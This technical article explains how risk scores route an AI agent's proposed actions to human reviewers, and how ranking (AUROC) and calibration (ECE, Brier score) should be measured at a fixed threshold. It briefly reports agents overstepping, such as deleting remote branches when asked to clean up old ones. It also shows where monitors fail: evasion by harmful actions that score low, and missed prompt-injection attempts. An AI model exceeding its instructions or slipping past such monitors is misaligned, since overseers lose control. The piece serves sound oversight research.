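# Ranking and calibration in language-model risk scores, and what a fixed escalation threshold needs

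## How does a risk score decide whether an agent's action goes to a human?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by proposing actions, such as a shell command, a file edit or an email, which other software carries out. Some of these actions do damage. Because a busy agent can propose hundreds of actions in a day, developers have begun to check them automatically instead of having a person approve each one. In one form of this check, a model gives each proposed action a risk score before it runs, with a higher number for more danger. The system escalates every action that scores at or above a fixed threshold, set in advance, by sending it to a human reviewer. All other actions run without review.

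### From a proposed command to a decision

Take the shell command `rm -rf /tmp/cache`, which deletes a folder of temporary files. It is the worked example in OpenHands' *Security*, a documentation page for a toolkit for building coding agents. The toolkit adds a field for risk to the form that the model fills in when it calls a tool. The model writes the command and, in the same output, enters HIGH in that field. The software stores the rating with the action and passes it to a confirmation policy, which compares it with the threshold. By default the threshold is HIGH and the comparison is "at or above", so the agent pauses and the folder stays where it is until the user agrees. Had the model entered MEDIUM, the command would have run at once. (There is also a rating of UNKNOWN, for actions without an analysis, and by default those go to the user too.)

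OpenHands rates risk with ordered words, and numerical scores work the same way. In *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate a phone's screen, a model called the Guardian gives the proposed action a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the action runs if *s* ≤ τ, where τ is the threshold. The comparison differs only for an action exactly at the threshold, which CORA runs and OpenHands stops.

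Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, now use a model's judgment in place of many approval prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, standing rules let routine actions through, and a classifier answers yes or no on each of the rest. A second, slower pass re-examines whatever the first one flagged (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Anthropic announced auto mode as the default on several plans in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and later extended this to most of its Claude apps. In Codex, a separate agent rules on requests to act outside the sandbox, the closed-off area where the main agent may work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing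 agent, which denied 7. The main agent found a safer route in 4 of those cases, so only 3 ended with a question to the user.

Both products return a verdict rather than a published probability, though both companies publish error rates. In Codex, the verdict comes with a written rationale, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. A verdict still depends on an implicit cut-off. Anthropic's first-pass prompt includes the instruction to "err on the side of blocking", which has the same effect as lowering a numerical threshold. However, outsiders can't see where the cut-off lies in either product, or move it by a known amount.

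### What "harmful" means

Measuring how well a threshold works requires a label, which is a rule that sorts actions into harmful and harmless. There are two natural rules. One counts an action as harmful if a reviewer would have refused it, and the other counts it as harmful if it did damage.

A careful reviewer may refuse an action that would have done no harm, or approve one that turns out to be harmful. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. A careful reviewer would refuse that command even if it later turned out that nobody needed the remote branches.

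Reviewers also approve dangerous actions, apparently often. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. If "harmful" meant "the reviewer refused it", about six in seven of these commands would count as harmless. The label would also change over a session, since testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic was making a case for automation, so the exact rate may not carry over to people working on their own projects. But the results are enough to show that a definition of harm based on what a reviewer would refuse must specify the reviewer, such as a tired user who clicks through or a careful one with time to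 look.

A refusal also depends on what the user asked for. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the Codex reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorized it clearly enough. A label based on damage does not reflect that permission, so deleting a database gets the same label whether or not the user asked for it.

The damage label is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody observes the damage from an action that a reviewer stopped. Test sets therefore tend to mix the two labels. Anthropic's set of 52 real "overeager" actions comes from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewing agent misses more cases when the test set includes destructive deletions and data tampering, mostly because the cases were not serious enough. The researchers often agreed with the agent on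 these cases, which the test set still counts as errors.

In some settings, anyone can check the label. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to judge 720 proposed code changes, each labeled by whether it had failed an archived set of automated tests. This label misses some problems, because a change can pass every test and still open a security hole.

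### What the number measures

Even once the label is fixed, a risk score can express the probability of harm, its severity, or a combination of the two. In ordinary use, "risk" covers both. The EU's AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as typically a function of impact and likelihood.

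Kudum and colleagues' prompt asks only for the probability, from 0 to 1, that a code change would fail the tests. In their scheme, the penalties for wrong decisions should affect only the threshold. But the probabilities changed when the prompt set the penalty for approving a bad change at ten times the penalty for rejecting a good one and included the resulting threshold. Across four systems, they moved by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, even though the code change and the evidence were the same. For one of the four, the movement was not clearly larger than the difference between two runs of an identical prompt. So even a number that a model reports as a probability may partly reflect the penalties for wrong decisions.

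Other scales measure severity but not likelihood. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's recorded tool calls on an ordered scale by properties of their effects. Anthropic graded flagged sessions for harm from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible action in the local workspace, 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. Some scales combine severity and likelihood. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model rate agents' actions from 0 to 3 for both, with 3 the safest. On such a scale, a likely minor harm and an unlikely severe one can get the same rating.

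Scores that look like probabilities but aren't are the hardest to interpret. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a number between 0 and 1, but their prompt defines the bands by impact. Scores up to 0.3 are for operations with "minimal potential impact", and scores of 0.85 or higher are for those with severe impact. The prompt does not name an event for the model to predict, so a score of 0.85 can't be read as an 85% chance that something will happen.

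A risk score is calibrated if, among the actions given a score *s*, the share that are harmful equals *s*. A rating of 7 out of 10 has no calibration because it does not stand for a frequency. If a model rates a thousand deletions at 7 and 40 of them turn out to be harmful, that count cannot show whether the rating was wrong. Dividing the rating by ten gives 0.7, which looks like a probability but is not tied to any event. The developer can specify one, for instance by asking for the probability that the command does damage if it runs unreviewed. A score of 0.7 then predicts that about 700 of every thousand actions with that score are harmful, and a count of 40 would show that the score is far too high.

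Ranking is a much weaker requirement than calibration. Actions rated 7 only need to be harmful more often than actions rated 4, whatever the two numbers stand for. A threshold of "7 or higher" works on such a scale, just as OpenHands' threshold works with words instead of numbers.

### Scorer A and the four outcomes

In an invented example, an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 would do damage if they ran without review. We label those 100 actions harmful, so the base rate, the share of all proposed actions that are harmful, is 1%. A model called scorer A estimates the probability of damage for each action, using only four values. The escalation threshold is 0.02.

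| Risk score | Actions | Harmful | Harmless | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8,000 | 8 | 7,992 | allow |
| 0.01 | 1,500 | 15 | 1,485 | allow |
| 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 380 | escalate |
| 0.57 | 100 | 57 | 43 | escalate |

Every action now falls into one of four groups, according to whether it was harmful and whether the system escalated it.

| | Escalated | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
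| Harmful | 77 (caught) | 23 (missed) | 100 |
| Harmless | 423 (false alarms) | 9,477 (rightly allowed) | 9,900 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

"Caught" here means only that the action reached a reviewer. If the reviewer is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers were, many of the 77 will run anyway. The table also counts all harmful actions equally, though their stakes differ a good deal.

Four rates describe the result, and they differ in what they divide by:

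- The missed-harm rate is the share of harmful actions that the system allows: 23 of 100, or 23%. The usual technical name is the false-negative rate.
- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that the system escalates: 423 of 9,900, or 4.3%.
- Precision is the share of escalated actions that are harmful: 77 of 500, or 15.4%. The reviewer looks at six or seven actions for each harmful one.
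- The harm rate among allowed actions, also called the false omission rate, is 23 of 9,500, or 0.24%.

The first and the last of these count the same 23 actions. A developer could truthfully report that the threshold misses almost a quarter of the harmful actions, or that 99.76% of the actions it allows are harmless. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 99% of the actions would have been harmless with no check at all. *CORA* uses a different denominator. Its target is the expected share of all actions that are both harmful and executed, here 23 of 10,000, or 0.23%. This is close to the 0.24% of allowed actions that are harmful only because the system allows nearly everything, and the two figures would differ more under a threshold that escalated most actions.

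Precision and the harm rate among allowed actions also depend heavily on the base rate. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, and the missed-harm and false-alarm rates stayed the same. The reviewer would still get well over 400 actions, about 8 of them harmful, and precision would fall below 2%. A team that measures precision on a test set full of attacks will therefore see lower precision on ordinary traffic, even if the missed-harm and false-alarm rates are the same there.

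Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. At 0.01, the system would escalate 2,000 actions and catch 92 of the 100 harmful ones. The 15 extra catches would take 1,500 extra reviews, or 100 per catch. A team using scorer A could have worked out that ratio beforehand, since one in a hundred of the actions it scores at 0.01 is harmful. If the scorer had instead rated the same actions "3 out of 10", the team would have had to run the experiment and count.

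Scorer A has two properties. It discriminates, meaning that it ranks harmful actions above harmless ones, since its higher scores go to groups with a larger share of harmful actions. It is also calibrated, meaning that its scores equal the rates at which the actions do damage. Comparing a score with 0.02 uses only order, but the choice of 0.02 may have relied on what the number means. If someone chose it because a 2% chance of damage was the most they would accept, a score of 0.02 has to mean a 2% chance. If they chose it by trying out cut-offs on past actions, the number may not need to mean anything. Which of the two properties does a fixed threshold need, and how much does the answer depend on how the threshold was chosen?

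## What does AUROC tell you about a risk score?

Scorer A catches 77 of the 100 harmful actions with a threshold of 0.02 and 92 with a threshold of 0.01. Both results depend on the threshold, so neither describes the score itself. To measure how well a score ranks actions across all thresholds, researchers usually report its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

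### From a moving threshold to a single number

The ROC curve has one point for each possible threshold. A point's height is the detection rate, the share of harmful actions that the system escalates (one minus the missed-harm rate). Its horizontal position is the false-alarm rate. A threshold above every score escalates nothing, so the first point is in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up and to the right until the system escalates everything. Scorer A gives only four scores, so its curve has five points.

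| Threshold | Harmful actions escalated | Detection rate | Harmless actions escalated | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.57 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.57 | 57 | 57% | 43 | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 77 | 77% | 423 | 4.3% |
| 0.01 | 92 | 92% | 1,908 | 19.3% |
| 0.001 | 100 | 100% | 9,900 | 100% |

A threshold of 0.02 gives the same point as 0.05, because no action scores between the two. Straight lines between the points complete the curve, and the area under it is 0.929. A score that ranked actions at random would follow the diagonal, with an area of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would have an area of 1.

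The area also has a meaning that needs no curve. Pick one harmful action and one harmless action at random. The AUROC is the probability that the harmful one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of the random harmful action and S⁻ is that of the random harmless one. Scorer A's 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless actions make 990,000 pairs. Each of the 57 harmful actions at 0.57 outscores 9,857 harmless ones and ties with 43, for 9,878.5 points. The same count gives 9,667 points for each harmful action at 0.05, 8,734.5 at 0.01 and 3,996 at 0.001. Multiplying these by the 57, 20, 15 and 8 harmful actions at those scores and adding the results gives 919,400 points, so the AUROC is 919,400 / 990,000, or 0.929.

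*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained this equivalence to radiologists with a similar table. One reader had rated 109 CT scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Pairing each normal scan with each abnormal one gave 2,958 pairs, and the AUROC was 0.893. The reader never gave a probability, and the calculation used the numbers 1 to 5 only as ranks. It therefore also works for ordered words such as OpenHands' MEDIUM and HIGH.

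Hanley and McNeil also worked out how much an AUROC would vary from sample to sample. Their AUROC of 0.893 has a standard error of 0.032. For scorer A the standard error is a little under 0.02, even with 10,000 actions, because only 100 of them are harmful. Another scorer with an AUROC of 0.94 on a new sample of that size might be no better than scorer A.

### What leaves AUROC unchanged

Applying a strictly increasing function to a scorer's scores doesn't change its AUROC, because every pair of actions keeps its order and every tie remains a tie. For example, if each of scorer A's scores is replaced with its square root, the four levels become roughly 0.03, 0.10, 0.22 and 0.75, and the AUROC is still 0.929. But the 400 actions that used to score 0.05, of which 5% are harmful, now score 0.22. If the threshold stays at 0.02, the system escalates all 10,000 actions.

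AUROC measures how well scores rank cases, so it does not show whether a score of 0.05 means a 5% risk. That requires measuring calibration separately. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, state that a high AUROC does not reflect calibrated probabilities. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, consider this a strength, because a measure of ranking should not change when recalibration leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The appendix to *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses AUROC to test predictions of wrong answers, also states that it measures discrimination rather than calibration.

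A change that merges levels can change AUROC, because it creates ties. If scorer A reported its two lowest levels as the same number, its AUROC would fall from 0.929 to 0.874, because the 1,500 actions at 0.01 would be tied with the 8,000 at 0.001. A model that writes only a few round numbers may lose some of its ranking this way.

AUROC also doesn't depend directly on the base rate. One axis of the ROC curve is the share of harmful actions that are flagged, and the other is the share of harmless actions that are flagged. If harmful actions became ten times rarer but were distributed across the four scores as before, the curve would not change.

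Precision would still fall at a lower base rate. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that go rogue, a language-model judge detected 95.4% of rogue cases with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. Rogue cases made up 8.1% of the test set, and about 60% of the judge's alerts were correct. With the same detection and false-alarm rates at scorer A's base rate of 1%, only about 15% would be correct.

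The invariance assumes that the mix of actions within each class stays the same, which may well be false for agents. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warn that a class can contain subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates. Suppose 50 more harmful actions appear in scorer A's traffic. If they are spread over the four scores in the same proportions as the first 100, the AUROC stays at 0.929. If all 50 look routine and score 0.001, perhaps because an attacker has learned which harmful actions get low scores, the AUROC falls to 0.754.

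Webb and Ting see the same difficulty where the class causally depends on the attributes. In *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, Fawcett and Flach (2005) distinguish two general types of domain. They argue that the criticism applies mainly to one type, and that there are real problems of the other type in which the curve should hold. Agent actions seem closer to the type where the criticism applies. Whether a deletion does damage depends on what it deletes and whether a backup exists, so the base rate usually changes because the mix of actions or their surroundings changed. An AUROC from last quarter's traffic, or from a test set full of staged attacks, is then only a rough guide.

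### Detection where false alarms are rare

A team with a fixed threshold uses only one point on the curve, and that point has little effect on the area under it. For scorer A, 83% of the area lies to the right of a false-alarm rate of 19.3%. In that region, the curve is a straight line from the threshold of 0.01 to the point where the system escalates everything, with no threshold in between. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) found a similar problem in a study of computer-assisted CT reading, where the area depended mostly on parts of the curve without patient data. They also object that AUROC ignores how common the disease is and how serious each kind of error is.

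Two scorers can therefore have the same AUROC and perform very differently at the threshold that matters. Suppose another scorer also sorts the 10,000 actions into four levels, with as many harmless actions at each level as scorer A. It places 20 harmful actions at the top level, 30 at the next, 49 at the third and 1 at the bottom. Its AUROC is also 0.929.

| False alarms | False-alarm rate | Caught by scorer A | Caught by the rival |
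|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.4% | 57 | 20 |
| 423 | 4.3% | 77 | 50 |
| 1,908 | 19.3% | 92 | 99 |
| 9,900 | 100% | 100 | 100 |

Scorer A's ROC curve rises steeply near the left edge and then flattens. The rival's curve rises more slowly, crosses scorer A's at a false-alarm rate of about 16%, and stays above it until both reach the top right corner. A team that can handle about 400 false alarms per 10,000 actions should clearly prefer scorer A, but a team that can handle 1,900 should choose the rival, which misses one harmful action at that level, while scorer A misses eight.

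One partial remedy is to measure the area only over the false-alarm rates a team could tolerate. For false-alarm rates up to 4.3%, scorer A's average detection rate is 63% and the rival's is 32%. A team that already knows its threshold can report the detection and false-alarm rates at that threshold.

Gao (2026) did this in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* for monitors built on activations, the internal numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. A small classifier turns the activations into a score, so the results may not carry over to ratings that a model writes. Gao fitted the monitors on one set of cases, fixed their thresholds on a second and measured the outcome on a third.

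The highest AUROC, 0.957, came from a monitor that combined activations with features of the text. Its task was to recognize high-stakes inputs, not to judge an agent's actions. At the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget, it detected 64% of those inputs, far fewer than a reader might expect from the AUROC alone.

Part of that shortfall comes from how the threshold was set. Gao required 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would stay within the budget, and had only 69 negative examples (inputs that were not high-stakes) for setting the threshold. With so few, the threshold had to sit at the highest score among them. On the test data, the monitor raised false alarms on 0.7% of the negative inputs, so most of the 5% budget went unused. The threshold for a 10% budget produced false alarms on 2.3% and detected 74% of the high-stakes inputs. A threshold that used the full 5% on the test data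 would therefore have detected at least 74%. In a second setting, where the monitor predicted whether a model would refuse a request, the AUROC was 0.935 and detection was 72% with the threshold for a 5% budget.

The setting closest to an agent's risky actions uses AgentDojo, a benchmark where an agent reads tool results containing planted instructions. Before the agent's next step, each monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry out those instructions. Gao ran each case ten times. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 over the individual attempts, but at its 5% threshold it missed every unsafe attempt in the 38 cases that had any.

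The contrast arises partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the 5% budget applies to whole cases. A case counts against the budget if any of its safe attempts sets off an alarm. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten attempts would produce at least one in 40% of cases. Keeping the rate per case at 5% requires a much higher threshold, and none of the unsafe attempts scored above it. The evidence is also thin. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases, and the test covers one small model and one kind of attack.

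The same arithmetic applies to Scorer A in ordinary use. Its false-alarm rate of 4.3% is per action, so a task with 20 harmless actions would stop for review at least once 58% of the time if the false alarms were independent. They probably aren't, since similar actions tend to get similar scores, so the true figure could be much lower. You can't calculate it from an AUROC computed over single actions.

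Choosing a monitor by its AUROC can lead to the wrong choice. For the refusal task, Gao retrained a monitor specifically for false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, yet at the 10% setting detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The retraining method isn't dependable, since Gao had already seen the test results when trying it and a similar attempt for the 5% setting cut detection from 72% to 57%. But the first result still shows that AUROC and detection at a threshold can move in opposite directions.

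### One AUROC for several kinds of action

An AUROC can also obscure what a score measures. Suppose the agent's 10,000 actions are 5,000 shell commands, of which 90 are harmful, and 5,000 file edits, of which 10 are harmful. A scorer based only on action type gives every shell command one score and every file edit a lower one. Each harmful command scores above all 4,990 harmless edits and ties with the 4,910 harmless commands. Each harmful edit ties with the harmless edits and scores below the harmless commands. Over all 990,000 pairs of a harmful and a harmless action, the AUROC is 0.70.

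Within each type, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The 0.70 does mean that reviewing shell commands finds more harm than reviewing actions at random, but the rule "escalate all shell commands" would do the same without a model. That rule would send the reviewer 5,000 commands, and the score wouldn't help identify the 90 harmful ones.

A score can look informative across a whole run because later steps differ from earlier ones, even if it does little to distinguish two actions at the same step. This may happen with real agents too. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of agents using four models, on runs of up to 50 steps. It did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

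Pooling can also make a good score look poor. Suppose a scorer gives harmless shell commands 0.2 and harmful ones 0.4, and gives harmless file edits 0.6 and harmful ones 0.8. The ranking is perfect within each type, but the AUROC over all actions is only 0.55 because every harmful command scores below every harmless edit. A separate threshold for each type would catch all 100 harmful actions without a false alarm, while a shared threshold could catch the 90 harmful commands only by also escalating all 5,000 edits.

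The relevant AUROC therefore depends on how the system applies its threshold. Pooled AUROC describes the ranking that a shared threshold uses, while AUROC within each action type shows whether the score can tell similar actions apart. Petersen and colleagues recommend comparing discrimination across groups for scores about people, and the same check makes sense for types of action. The check should also cover error rates at the threshold. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a monitor that used only visible information had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall and 14.3% on tasks in the Slack workplace-chat environment. These rates are rough because there were only two false alarms, but both occurred in Slack.

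## What does it mean for a risk score to match the harm rate, and how is the match measured?

AUROC uses only the order of the scores. To find out whether a score of 0.05 goes with a 5% chance of harm, a team has to collect the actions that got 0.05 and count how many of them were harmful. That share is the harm rate at the score, written m(s):

m(s) = harmful actions with score s / all actions with score s

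A scorer is calibrated if m(s) = s at every score it gives. Scorer A gave 0.05 to 400 actions, of which 20 were harmful, so m(0.05) = 20/400 = 0.05. Its other three scores also match their harm rates.

Calibration is a property of groups of actions, not single ones. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, points out that one calibrated forecaster can put the chance of rain at 60% while another puts it at 30% for the same day. Both can be calibrated because each number is an average over a different set of days. A scorer that gives 0.01 to all 10,000 actions is also calibrated, since 1% of them are harmful, but its scores don't help anyone decide which ones to review.

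Scores can also match the harm rate for a whole group of actions but not for the subgroups within it. Suppose the 400 actions scored 0.05 are 200 shell commands, 18 of them harmful, and 200 file edits, 2 of them harmful. The harm rate for all 400 is still 5%, but it is 9% for the commands and 1% for the edits. Gopalan and Hu describe a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires the match to hold within each of many subgroups.

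The harm rate at a score also depends on the traffic. If each of the four levels had a tenth as many harmful actions and the same number of harmless ones, m(0.57) would fall from 57% to about 12%. Scorer A would no longer be calibrated, though its AUROC would not change.

### Scorer B and the reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the harm rate m(s) against the score s. For a calibrated scorer, every point lies on the diagonal. The score overstates the risk at points below the diagonal and understates it at points above.

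Scorer A's diagram has four points, all on the diagonal. Three of them, which represent 99% of the actions, are in the bottom left corner at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. The fourth is at 0.57.

A second scorer, B, sorts the same 10,000 actions into the same four groups in the same order and gives the groups scores of 0.05, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.95. Its AUROC is therefore also 0.929, but all four of its points lie below the diagonal. For example, only 5% of the actions it scores at 0.50 are harmful.

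Most published diagrams group the scores into bins and plot one point per bin. Bins are unnecessary when a scorer gives only a few distinct values, as language models often do. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016), a study of simple point systems for medicine and criminal justice, plots the observed risk at each distinct score and uses bins only for models with more than 30 distinct scores. Its diagrams show faults that a single summary number would not show. In some models the observed risk falls as the predicted risk rises, and one model's predictions cover only the range from 20% to 60%.

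### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of a reliability diagram is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between score and harm rate, with each score weighted by w(s), the share of actions that received it:

ECE = Σ w(s) · |s − m(s)|

Scorer A has no gaps, so its ECE is 0. Scorer B's works out as follows.

| Scorer B's score | Share of actions | Harm rate | Gap | Share × gap |
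|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.0392 |
| 0.20 | 15% | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.0285 |
| 0.50 | 4% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0180 |
| 0.95 | 1% | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.0038 |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.0895 |

On average, scorer B's score is about 9 percentage points too high. The two largest gaps contribute less than a quarter of that average because they cover only 5% of the actions.

A low ECE doesn't show that a score is useful. In Ustun and Rudin's data on a bank's telemarketing calls, one method rounded all of a model's coefficients to zero, so the model predicted the same 11.9% chance of success for every call. The actual success rate was 11.3%. The model's calibration error on the training data was 0.6%, the lowest of all the methods they compared, but its AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance.

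### The Brier score

The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (s − y)² over all actions, where s is the risk score and y is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. Lower is better. A harmful action scored at 0.57 adds 0.43², or about 0.18, to the sum, and a harmless one with the same score adds 0.57², or about 0.32.

Scorer A has a Brier score of 0.0066. Although it is perfectly calibrated, its Brier score can't be zero because each of its four groups contains both harmful and harmless actions. Giving every action the constant risk score of 0.01 produces a Brier score of 0.0099.

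Lin and colleagues credit Murphy (1973) with splitting the Brier score into three parts. With b for the base rate, the split is:

Brier score = Σ w(s) · (s − m(s))² − Σ w(s) · (m(s) − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first sum measures miscalibration. Like ECE, it averages the gaps between score and harm rate, but it squares them first. The second sum measures how widely the harm rates at different scores spread around the base rate. It lowers the Brier score because a wide spread means the scorer has separated dangerous groups from safe ones. The last term, b(1 − b), is the uncertainty from the base rate alone, and no scorer can change it.

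| | Miscalibration | Spread of harm rates | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 0 | 0.0033 | 0.0099 | 0.0066 |
| Scorer B | 0.0169 | 0.0033 | 0.0099 | 0.0235 |
| Constant 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

Scorer B does worse than the constant 1% score, although it ranks actions far better. Its groups are as informative as scorer A's, but its scores, read as probabilities, are too far from the groups' actual harm rates.

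Because the Brier score adds miscalibration and subtracts spread, very different scorers can have the same Brier score. If scorer A gave 0.336 instead of 0.05 to the 400 actions it scores at 0.05, the order and the AUROC would not change, but its Brier score would rise to 0.0099. The constant has the same Brier score, though it is calibrated and can't rank at all. Only the separate miscalibration and spread terms show that the altered scorer A needs its scores corrected and the constant doesn't.

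The spread also differs from AUROC, because two scorers can have the same AUROC but different spreads. Almost all of scorer A's spread, 96%, comes from the 100 actions at its top score, where the harm rate is 57 times the base rate. The rival scorer whose ROC curve crossed scorer A's has the same AUROC of 0.929, but its top group contains only 20 harmful actions. Its spread is 0.0009, less than a third of scorer A's, so its Brier score would be about 0.0090 even with perfect calibration.

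### Why ECE is a poor guide when harm is rare

Researchers often compute ECE with ten bins of equal width, replacing s and m(s) in the formula with the average score and the harm rate in each bin. The first bin, from 0 to 0.1, contains 9,900 of scorer A's 10,000 actions as well as the threshold of 0.02. An error can therefore move actions across the threshold without moving them out of this bin.

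Suppose a third scorer matches scorer A except that it gives the 8,000 safest actions a score of 0.00275 instead of 0.001, and the 400 actions with a 5% harm rate a score of 0.015 instead of 0.05. The ranking of the actions is unchanged. In the first bin, the overstated risk of the 8,000 offsets the understated risk of the 400, so the ten-bin ECE is 0. But at a threshold of 0.02, the 400 actions now run without review, which raises the number of missed harmful actions from 23 to 43.

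Bins with equal numbers of actions don't solve the problem. With 1,000 of scorer A's actions in each, the last bin would contain 500 actions scored 0.01, 400 scored 0.05 and 100 scored 0.57, and the threshold would again fall inside it. Kängsepp et al. (2025), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, propose choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, which tests each choice on data held out from the fit. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but it doesn't guarantee a boundary near the threshold.

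If scores vary continuously, leaving out the bins creates a different problem, because a tiny change in the scores can change the ECE sharply. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common cases, one that always has the outcome and one that never does. A forecaster who says 0.5 for both is calibrated, with an ECE of 0. If the forecasts move slightly in the right direction, to 0.501 for the first case and 0.499 for the second, the ECE jumps to 0.499. With bins, the result depends on how many there are. An odd number puts both forecasts in the middle bin and gives 0, while an even number separates them and gives nearly 0.5. The survey also covers smooth calibration error, an alternative that changes only slightly when the forecasts do.

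Measured ECE also depends on sample size. Even a perfectly calibrated scorer will show some gaps between its scores and the observed harm rates in a finite sample, and because ECE takes absolute values, gaps in opposite directions at different scores don't cancel. Scorer A's true ECE is 0, but if a team tested it on 1,000 actions with the same mix of scores, the measured ECE would average about 0.004. With 10,000 actions, it would average about 0.0013.

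The third scorer's true ECE, computed score by score, is only 0.0028, even though its error nearly doubles the number of missed harmful actions. That is less than a faultless scorer would typically show on 1,000 actions, and about a thirtieth of scorer B's ECE. It is so low because ECE averages over all the actions, and 96% of them have almost no gap between score and harm rate. A scorer that gave every action a 0 would have an ECE of just 0.01.

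ECE shows the same weakness on real data. Ferrer and Ramos (2025), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, compare ECE with a measure they call calibration loss, which is the improvement in a system's overall score when a recalibration step is added. In one test, a system judged whether both voice recordings in a pair came from the same speaker. Only 1% of the roughly 720,000 pairs belonged to the rarer class. The ECE was 0.2%, which suggests that the scores needed no recalibration. But recalibration reduced the log loss, another overall measure of probability forecasts, by about a sixth. It also reduced the total penalty for wrong decisions by about a fifth when missing the rarer class was penalized ten times as heavily as a false alarm.

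### The case for proper scoring rules

Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration measures should play no part in judging how good a system's probabilities are, and they recommend proper scoring rules instead. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, explains that a scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score and the log loss are both proper. The log loss of one action is minus the logarithm of the probability that the scorer gave to what happened.

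A proper scoring rule measures the losses someone would incur by taking the probabilities at face value when making decisions. The Brier score, for example, can be derived by giving each false alarm at threshold t a penalty of 2t and each missed harmful action a penalty of 2(1 − t). An action's term in the Brier score is its average penalty over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A harmful action scored at s is missed at every threshold above s, so its term is (1 − s)². *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits Schervish with the general result that every proper scoring rule is a mixture of such losses, each calculated at the threshold that suits its penalties.

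On this view, the constant score shows that calibration isn't sufficient. Ferrer and Ramos show that it isn't necessary either by comparing two systems that sort images into ten classes. One had been recalibrated and had a log loss of 0.101, on a scale where a constant forecast of the class frequencies gets 1. The other had a log loss of 0.092, even though it was clearly miscalibrated and recalibration would have removed a fifth of that loss. Someone who had to use one of the two as it stood should choose the miscalibrated one, because its loss is lower.

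Ferrer and Ramos would still measure calibration during development to decide whether a recalibration step is worth adding. It is plainly worth adding for scorer B, because replacing each of its four scores with the harm rate observed at that score turns it into scorer A and cuts its Brier score by 72%.

This is a strong case against choosing between scorers by their ECE. However, a proper scoring rule averages over many thresholds, and a team with one fixed threshold doesn't care about them all equally. The third scorer's Brier score is 0.00669, against 0.00664 for scorer A, a difference of less than 1%. Nearly all of that difference comes from the narrow range of thresholds between 0.015 and 0.05. The log loss gives more weight to low thresholds, which is why Ferrer and Ramos prefer it to the Brier score for high-stakes uses. It is 5.5% higher for the third scorer than for scorer A (0.0311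 against 0.0295). But a single harmful action with a score of exactly 0 makes the log loss infinite, which is a problem for models that write round numbers.

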